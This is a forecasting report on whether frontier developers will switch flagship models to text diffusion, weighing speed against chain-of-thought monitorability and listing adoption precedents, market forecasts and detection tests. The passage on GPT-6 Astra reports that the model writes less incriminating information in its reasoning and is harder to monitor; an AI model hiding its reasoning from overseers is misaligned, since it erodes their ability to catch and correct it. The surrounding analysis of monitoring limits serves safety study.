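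A developer could record the canvas after every step and give the monitor the whole history. This might reveal more than an ordinary chain of thought, since it would include words that the model generated and then dropped. But with 12 steps per canvas, the monitor would have to read roughly 12 times as much text, and a flagship model already generates a great deal.

### What could bring the objection back

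The study weakens the safety objection to models like DiffusionGemma. Developers can no longer assume that diffusion makes reasoning much harder to read, and they have a set of tests to run before deciding whether to use it. Google's researchers studied their own company's model, so an outside replication would help. They released their tool for calculating serial depth, and Google has published the model's weights.

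Engels and colleagues warn against applying their result to all diffusion models. DiffusionGemma's signal stays close to ordinary words because of how the software computes it, and another design might not have this property. They also warn that extensive training on outcomes alone could make the states more opaque, and a flagship would need much more of this training than DiffusionGemma received. A developer could keep the 3% cut-off throughout training and use, which would force the model to pass on its guesses as a short list of tokens. It is unknown whether those tokens would still mean what they appear to mean after heavy reward training.

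Larger canvases would also weaken the result, because a model with a canvas of several thousand tokens instead of 256 could revise a whole chain of thought before finalizing any of it.

Continuous diffusion would revive the objection most directly, because it works on vectors until it converts them to words at the end. Both the canvas and the signal that accompanies it would be unreadable between steps. The danger grows with the number of steps, so a continuous model that finished in one or two would add little opaque depth. Many steps over a long canvas would be the hardest combination to monitor, though it may also be the most useful for difficult problems.

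### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI has already faced a similar choice between efficiency and readable reasoning over another technique. In September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes each token through some of its layers several times, rather than once as an ordinary transformer does, so it does more computation between readable tokens. Kahn writes that, in published studies, looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation.

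OpenAI adopted the technique but says it limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Within hours of the report, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is the best documented case of a frontier developer holding back an efficient design for the sake of monitoring. However, outsiders haven't verified the account, and OpenAI may have given up little by limiting the technique. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. The post includes a literature summary, written by Claude Fable, in which the largest looped model published so far uses only two loops. OpenAI might have stopped at a similar number for purely technical reasons.

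Many safety researchers objected even to this limited use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI would be violating one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since a developer can raise the number of loops later. One reason for calm, according to Raschka, is that looping adds hidden computation just as extra layers do, so a larger model would have much the same effect. But the comparison also shows how limited developers' restraint has been, because they have kept building larger models.

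OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computation. It was therefore willing to spend computation on monitoring, but it did not withhold its best model when monitoring became less reliable. No frontier developer is publicly known to have abandoned a faster design to keep reasoning readable, though a company might never announce an idea it had dropped.

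Wanting to read a model's reasoning probably makes labs only slightly less likely to adopt one like DiffusionGemma, though they would resist a continuous design much more strongly. The concern may matter most at OpenAI, which relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring and has just been through a public dispute about it, whereas Google already has a favourable study of its own model. Even a modest safety concern could tip a close decision, because diffusion may be only about twice as fast as an autoregressive flagship with a good draft model.

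This restraint could weaken before diffusion is good enough for a flagship. Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is diminishing, partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. As an autoregressive model's text reveals less, a developer has less to lose by switching to diffusion. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI already argues that chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile to be the basis for long-term safety, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who advised the DiffusionGemma study, calls it the best safety tool available. The decline could also strengthen the restraint at OpenAI, because each loss brings the company closer to its unnamed limit and leaves less room for an architecture that hides more. OpenAI is working on monitors that read a network's internal activity, which could make it less dependent on readable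 reasoning. But Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts that strong methods for interpreting that activity will exist within a year.

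## How long a switch could take, and which signs would come first

Earlier changes in model design give a rough idea of how long a developer would take to adopt diffusion in its flagship, once it wanted to and was satisfied that people could still read the reasoning. In the table below, "wide use" means that at least three of the five frontier developers have documented the change in a leading model, the same majority that level 4 requires.

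| Change | First convincing paper | First large model | Wide use at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | June 2020 (GShard, 600 billion parameters) | April 2025 |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | January 2025 (DeepSeek R1) | September 2024 (OpenAI's o1-preview) | early 2025 |
| Multi-token prediction | November 2018, revived in April 2024 | December 2024 (DeepSeek V3) | in open models by 2026, undocumented in most closed ones |
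| State-space and hybrid attention layers | December 2023 (Mamba) | August 2024 (Jamba 1.5 Large, 398 billion parameters) | no documented case among the five |

Mixture-of-experts took the longest to be adopted. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google showed in a 2017 paper that a network could hold far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. In February 2024, Google confirmed that Gemini 1.5 used the design. xAI confirmed it for Grok-1 a month later, and Meta for Llama 4 in April 2025, more than eight years after the paper. Press reports in 2023 said GPT-4 used it too, but OpenAI never confirmed them.

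Reasoning models spread in about six months. OpenAI released o1-preview before anyone had published a full method for training one. Raschka recalls in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that it was a big deal when DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning-like behaviour. By the end of March 2025, xAI, Anthropic and Google had all released reasoning versions of leading models.

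The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* traces parallel drafting back to blockwise decoding, a 2018 method in which extra output heads predict several upcoming tokens. Few developers used this kind of multi-token prediction until researchers at Meta returned to the idea in April 2024, and DeepSeek trained V3 with it eight months later.

State-space layers replace the growing KV cache with a fixed-size summary, which saves memory on long texts. Hybrid models combine these layers, or the related linear attention, with ordinary attention. Brendan O'Donoghue, who leads text-diffusion research at Google DeepMind, told the podcast The Information Bottleneck that he didn't know of any huge effect from state-space models on frontier models yet. His host replied that recent open models use such layers in part of the network.

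### Why reasoning spread faster than the rest

Reasoning made models much better at mathematics and programming. Customers could see the difference immediately, and developers without reasoning models had a worse product within weeks. Reasoning also ran on existing software, because a reasoning model is an ordinary autoregressive model that generates more text.

The other changes mainly save money or time. Developers had to rebuild part of their systems before mixture-of-experts saved them anything, because it needed new software to send tokens to the right experts and spread those experts across many processors. Multi-token prediction needs only a small added module, which probably explains why developers adopted it quickly once large models had made slow decoding expensive. State-space layers save the most on long contexts, but their fixed-size summary can lose details that a full cache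 would keep, and most developers have been unwilling to give up ordinary attention entirely.

Diffusion most resembles the state-space case. It offers speed, but its best-documented conversion lost quality on hard problems, and it needs changes to serving and training software. Even comparing it with mixture-of-experts makes it look better than it is, because mixture-of-experts saves money in a busy data centre by reducing the computation per token, whereas diffusion increases that computation and saves most on underused processors.

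The state-space case also suggests that diffusion might be adopted only in part. Developers added state-space layers to otherwise familiar models. Similarly, DeepSeek and others already use small diffusion-like networks as drafters for a main model. As those drafters improve, developers have less reason to replace the main model.

### Machine translation tried this before

None of the four changes altered the order in which a model generates text. Machine translation is a closer precedent. *Continuous diffusion language models* mentions that researchers in that field explored non-autoregressive generation before anyone applied diffusion to text.

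In November 2017, Jiatao Gu and colleagues proposed a translator that wrote every word of a sentence at the same time. Because it chose the words independently, it produced clashes like "she sell", which many later papers tried to fix. In 2020, Jungo Kasai and colleagues found that the comparisons had used needlessly slow autoregressive models. They moved most of the layers into the part of the network that reads the source sentence and left a single layer to write the translation. The autoregressive model then translated better than strong parallel models at a similar speed, and parallel translation never displaced the autoregressive method.

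The parallel with drafting weakens the case for diffusion, since DiffusionGemma's sevenfold speedup over Gemma 4 without a drafter also shrinks to about twofold when Gemma 4 uses a good one. But the translation models of that period were tiny, usually wrote a sentence in one or a few passes, and had no equivalent of DiffusionGemma's second training stage. A chain of thought is also far longer than a sentence, so a given speedup saves more time.

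### A rough timetable

Diffusion's nearest equivalent to GShard is LLaDA 2.0 Flash, which had reached 100 billion parameters by December 2025. For mixture-of-experts, Gemini 1.5 came 44 months after GShard, and Llama 4 came 58 months after GShard. At the same pace, diffusion would reach level 3 in August 2029 and level 4 in October 2030.

That calculation assumes that diffusion will succeed, which the state-space and translation cases give good reason to doubt. It also depends on arbitrary starting points. Reasoning took six months if one counts from o1-preview, but over three years if one counts from the chain-of-thought paper of January 2022. Multi-token prediction took eight months or six years to reach a large model, depending on which paper one counts as convincing. Dates for closed models are too late whenever a company used a technique before disclosing it.

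The sample is also biased toward changes that succeeded, because dozens of proposed replacements for the transformer have disappeared without anyone recording how long they took to fail. O'Donoghue compares diffusion to the transistor, which took a while to replace the vacuum tube. The comparison illustrates how a better technology can start out behind, but people could have said the same of every failed rival. Four or five cases suggest at most that changes with a large, obvious gain in quality can spread within a year, while those that cut costs tend to take several years or be only partly adopted.

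Some of the delay would come from practical work. O'Donoghue expects data to carry over almost unchanged, but says a developer would have to revise its network design, scaling laws, reinforcement-learning algorithms and training systems. His team mostly kept the design choices that Google had made for Gemini, and he thinks this reduced quality somewhat. The team also found the safety benchmarks somewhat harder to pass with DiffusionGemma than with the autoregressive model. None of these tasks sounds likely to take years once a company has decided to switch, so the longer delay would probably come before that decision.

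### What forecasters have said

Few people have published forecasts on this subject, and no known forecast matches level 3. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI progress, has no known forecast about text diffusion.

The closest question is Polymarket's *Will a dLLM (diffusion large language model) be the top AI model before 2027?* It resolves to Yes if such a model has, or ties for, the highest score on the Chatbot Arena text leaderboard at any time before the end of 2026. The developer's documents must show that the model relies mainly on diffusion, or on repeated denoising, to produce its text. This question is broader than level 3 because a model from Inception would count, but also narrower because a diffusion flagship in second place would not.

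Polymarket showed a chance of 5% on 18 May, 9% three days later and about 6% on 12 June. The rise in May could have come from one small bet, because only 71 people had traded by June, for a total of about $2,000. The largest of the 25 most recent trades was worth $95. Someone certain the answer was no could have made 6 cents on every 94 by waiting until December. That is too little to attract much attention, so the true consensus may well have been lower.

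Another question, Polymarket's *Will xAI release a dLLM by June 30?*, stood at 5% on 25 April 2026. The model had to be publicly available but did not have to be a flagship, so the question concerned levels 1 and 2. Google's list of text diffusion models from that summer includes none from xAI.

Manifold's question *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* covers any new design by the end of 2026. The model must be "meaningfully different from an auto-regressive transformer", much better in some important respect and roughly equal at most tasks. The question's author confirmed that a diffusion model would qualify if it generated text mainly by diffusion and met the other conditions. Manifold traders put the chance at 46% in August 2025, 39% in September and 28% by 9 May 2026.

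Those figures are best treated as an upper limit on what the traders expected from diffusion, since state-space models could also satisfy the question. One automated trader estimated 75% because of Mamba-3, a new state-space model, and another trader told it to recheck the criteria. Manifold also uses play money.

More forecasts exist on "neuralese", reasoning that a model passes along as vectors instead of words:

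- Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* gave 38% for January 2027, 54% for January 2028 and 87% for January 2030, as of December 2025.
- Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* gave 39%, 57% and 65% for the starts of 2027, 2028 and 2029, as of April 2026.
- Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had a median of 19 June 2027 among 13 forecasters.
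- Metaculus' *By May 15, 2025, will there be a frontier reasoning model* (2025) put the chance of reasoning mostly outside natural language at 18%, and the answer was No.

None of these can substitute for a diffusion forecast. A flagship built like DiffusionGemma might count under the first question's definition, because self-conditioning carries vectors from one step to the next, but a masked model without self-conditioning would not. The second question's author ruled that models that run the same weights repeatedly count, so GPT-6 Astra's reported loops might settle that question even if no frontier model uses diffusion.

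Researchers have made bolder predictions, usually without dates. Brodsky's *Diffusion models challenge GPT as next-generation AI emerges* quotes the IBM engineer Benjamin Hoover, who thought it was "a matter of two or three years before most people start switching". He was reacting to the first Mercury model of February 2025, so he expected the switch to start between about early 2027 and early 2028. "Most people" could mean ordinary developers choosing a fast model, which is much easier to achieve than getting labs to change their flagship models.

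Stefano Ermon of Inception argued for diffusion in March in The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *Diffusion LLM & Why the Future of AI Won't Be Autoregressive* (2026), but the episode's description doesn't say when the switch would happen. On the same podcast, O'Donoghue said he still hopes diffusion will replace autoregression or at least supplement it. He gave no date for that, but said AI systems might use diffusion to improve themselves "in a couple of years". A commenter in a LessWrong thread on Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion expected to find out "in the next few years" whether diffusion was the future of general-purpose AI.

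According to a summary in daily.dev's *The state of LLMs 2025*, Raschka made a more modest prediction, that diffusion models for low-latency tasks would emerge in 2026. That prediction has been more accurate, since Mercury 2 and DiffusionGemma both fit the description.

### Eight indicators

The published forecasts leave the question largely open, so specific events are more useful signs of a switch. The thresholds and lead times below are judgements based on the precedents and on how often developers release new models.

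| Indicator | Threshold | Level it would signal | Likely lead time | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular product | A frontier developer sells a diffusion model beside its others, documents the method and doesn't call it experimental | 2 | None for level 2, one to three years for level 3 | The model may stay in a niche where speed matters most |
| Conversion with little loss | A converted model of at least 100 billion parameters loses at most 1 point on average and 3 on competition mathematics | 3 | 6 to 18 months | Easy tests can hide the loss |
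| Independent score | An outside tester puts a diffusion model within 3 points of a flagship released in the same half-year, on the same version of an index | 3 | 6 to 12 months | The developer may have tuned it to public tests |
| Cost under load | A finished task costs less than with a well-drafted autoregressive model of equal quality, on the same processors with 256 simultaneous requests | 2, then 3 | One to two years | The autoregressive model may be badly tuned |
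| Very large model trained from scratch | At least 1 trillion parameters, with a scaling curve fitted to smaller runs | 3 | One to two years | Size doesn't guarantee quality, and conversion may make this step unnecessary |
| Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks | A diffusion model gains as much as an autoregressive one of similar size and starting ability, on tasks of 100 or more actions | 3 | One to two years | The learning may have happened before conversion |
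| Changed behaviour of a service | Two independent technical signs of diffusion persist for several weeks | 2 or 3 | None, since the switch has already happened | Buffering and drafting can look similar |
| Better drafting (a sign against) | A flagship averages 10 tokens per pass on mixed text in ordinary service | Makes 3 less likely | 6 to 12 months | The figure may come only from code |

The first public signs would probably be research results on conversion and cost, because academics and chip companies publish them. A regular small product would come next. But a frontier developer could keep its own experiments secret until launch. OpenAI's use of loops in Astra became public through a press report in September 2026, the month the model came out, so outsiders had almost no warning.

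### How close each sign is

A regular product that uses text diffusion may be the first sign to appear. O'Donoghue said that Google has already deployed text diffusion in on-device products, which he didn't name, mostly because they need quick responses. He also said that his team was exploring a version for Android phones. These products fall short of level 2 as defined here because customers can't select and pay for a model inside a device feature, but they go beyond the experimental status that Google officially gives DiffusionGemma.

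The other signs are further off. Conversion lowered DiffusionGemma's scores by about 8 points on average and by 19 on competition mathematics. In the June 2026 version of the index, Mercury 2 was almost 39 points behind the leading flagship. The 3-point threshold comes from the same index, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were 5 points apart. Customers plainly accept differences of that size for other reasons, such as price or speed.

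OpenAI may care most about the cost of serving many requests at once. O'Donoghue claimed to know "for a fact" that OpenAI is not pursuing diffusion because a busy service would need more chips to answer the same number of requests. He works for a competitor, and OpenAI has not confirmed his claim, but his reasoning is consistent with published measurements. In Google's own test, diffusion lost its advantage over autoregressive decoding at about 32 simultaneous requests, and the adaptive Optimus system was still 9.3% behind at 256.

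Better sampling and newer chips should both raise that crossover. O'Donoghue thinks a sampler that coordinated tokens well enough to halve the number of passes would probably close the gap. In the idealised cost calculation, however, going from 12 denoising steps to 6 would raise the crossover only from 23 requests to 42. O'Donoghue also expects processors to gain calculating speed faster than memory bandwidth. If the ratio of speed to bandwidth also doubled, the crossover would reach 84. Long contexts would raise it further, but a popular flagship model with hundreds of short requests per batch would still be cheaper to run autoregressively.

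Nobody has announced a diffusion model with a trillion parameters. When asked what stood in the way of one with five trillion, O'Donoghue first wondered who would pay for it. He guesses that a diffusion model trained from scratch would come close to matching an autoregressive model trained on the same tokens. This seems to conflict with estimates that diffusion needs 16 to 20 times the computation. However, those studies used smaller models and measured prediction error rather than the quality of finished answers.

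A scaling curve would be more informative than the size alone. In *Why diffusion language models are the future*, Dimitri von Rütte predicts that diffusion models will have a lower loss floor, the part of the prediction error that no amount of training removes. He calls this perhaps his most speculative prediction. If several training runs confirmed it, a developer would have a reason other than speed to switch, and judging by the history of reasoning models, its competitors would probably follow quickly.

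Diffusion models remain largely untested on long agent tasks. Ma and colleagues list unstable training under sparse rewards as one of three main obstacles to using reinforcement learning with these models, and rewards are very sparse when an agent gets only one score after hours of work. O'Donoghue is more optimistic. In his experience, diffusion models produce more varied answers because the sampler keeps adding fresh noise, so a batch of attempts is more likely to include a success.

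Ni and colleagues measured the opposite on masked models, which solved fewer problems over many attempts when they could fill in tokens in any order. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks, so both findings could be right. Anyone with a few processors could check by giving DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 a thousand attempts at each problem in a hard set. If DiffusionGemma solved more of them despite its lower score on single attempts, that would be an early sign in favour of diffusion.

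### Detecting a switch that nobody announced

A level counts as reached only when the developer documents it, but outsiders could suspect a change much earlier, most obviously from the way text streams. Drafted text arrives in small, uneven groups, while text from a diffusion model would arrive one canvas at a time, with a pause before each.

A developer can hide this by holding text back and releasing it at a steady rate. Many flagship models also show only a summary of their reasoning, so the visible stream may reveal how the model generated its answer but not how it generated its reasoning.

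Total response time is harder to disguise. DiffusionGemma's 12 denoising steps and one encoding pass take about 0.18 seconds per canvas on an H100. A 250-token answer fits in one canvas, but a 260-token answer needs two and could take up to twice as long. An autoregressive model would take only about 4% longer for the extra 10 tokens. A tester could turn thinking off, request texts of many lengths, and look for regular jumps in response time. Changes in traffic would obscure these jumps, so the tester would have to repeat each length many times. A developer could also smooth out the jumps by varying the model's block size.

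Token probabilities allow a more precise test. When an autoregressive model samples without any adjustment, its tokens are on average exactly as surprising as its own probabilities imply:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[H_i\right]$$

The left side is the average surprisal of the tokens the model wrote, and $H_i$ is the entropy of its probabilities at position *i*. If a model gives "sells" 70% and "sold" 30%, both sides equal 0.61. A process that always wrote "sells" would have an average surprisal of 0.36.

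Missing or strange probabilities are not a reliable sign of a switch. O'Donoghue points out that DiffusionGemma can score text in its autoregressive mode, which gives exact probabilities, so a developer could generate text by diffusion and still return probabilities that look ordinary. These would usually fail the test because the text came from a different process, though exact speculative decoding would pass. The test works only if the service returns enough probabilities to estimate the entropy and lets the customer turn off all sampling adjustments, which services for flagship models often don't do.

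Another possible test relies on a diffusion model's ability to revise an answer after working out the reasoning that follows it. With thinking turned off, the tester would give the model the same hard arithmetic problems twice, asking first for only the answer, then for the answer followed by an explanation. In an autoregressive model, the explanation comes too late to help. If accuracy rose sharply whenever an explanation followed within the same few hundred tokens, diffusion would be a likely cause. Asking for an explanation might itself make a model more careful, so the tester should also ask for explanations of something irrelevant.

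One sign would not be enough to conclude that an undisclosed switch had happened. Suppose the initial chance of such a switch is 5%, and a given sign is ten times as likely with diffusion as without it. Seeing that sign raises the chance to about 34%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 84%.

### Signs that a switch is becoming less likely

Better drafting would weaken the case for diffusion the most. Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second without a drafter, so 10 tokens per pass would take it to about 2,000 if drafting and checking took no time, well above DiffusionGemma's 1,479. Current drafters fall well short of 10 tokens per pass, and Kimi K3's gets fewer than five even on predictable text. A drafter that did well only on code would still weaken the case considerably, because programmers are among the customers most willing to pay for speed.

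Cheaper specialised chips would have a similar effect. If OpenAI offered the speed of its Ultrafast service to everyone at close to the standard price, few customers would gain from a flagship diffusion model.

A lack of new releases would also be informative, though it would take longer to interpret. Google released DiffusionGemma thirteen months after demonstrating Gemini Diffusion. If it has released neither a larger successor nor a regular diffusion product by the end of 2027, its researchers have probably run into problems or failed to get more computation. The evidence against a switch would be stronger if Nvidia bought Inception and then moved the team to robotics. A new Mercury model that outside testers again placed among the small models would be weaker evidence, since Inception may lack the money to train a larger one.
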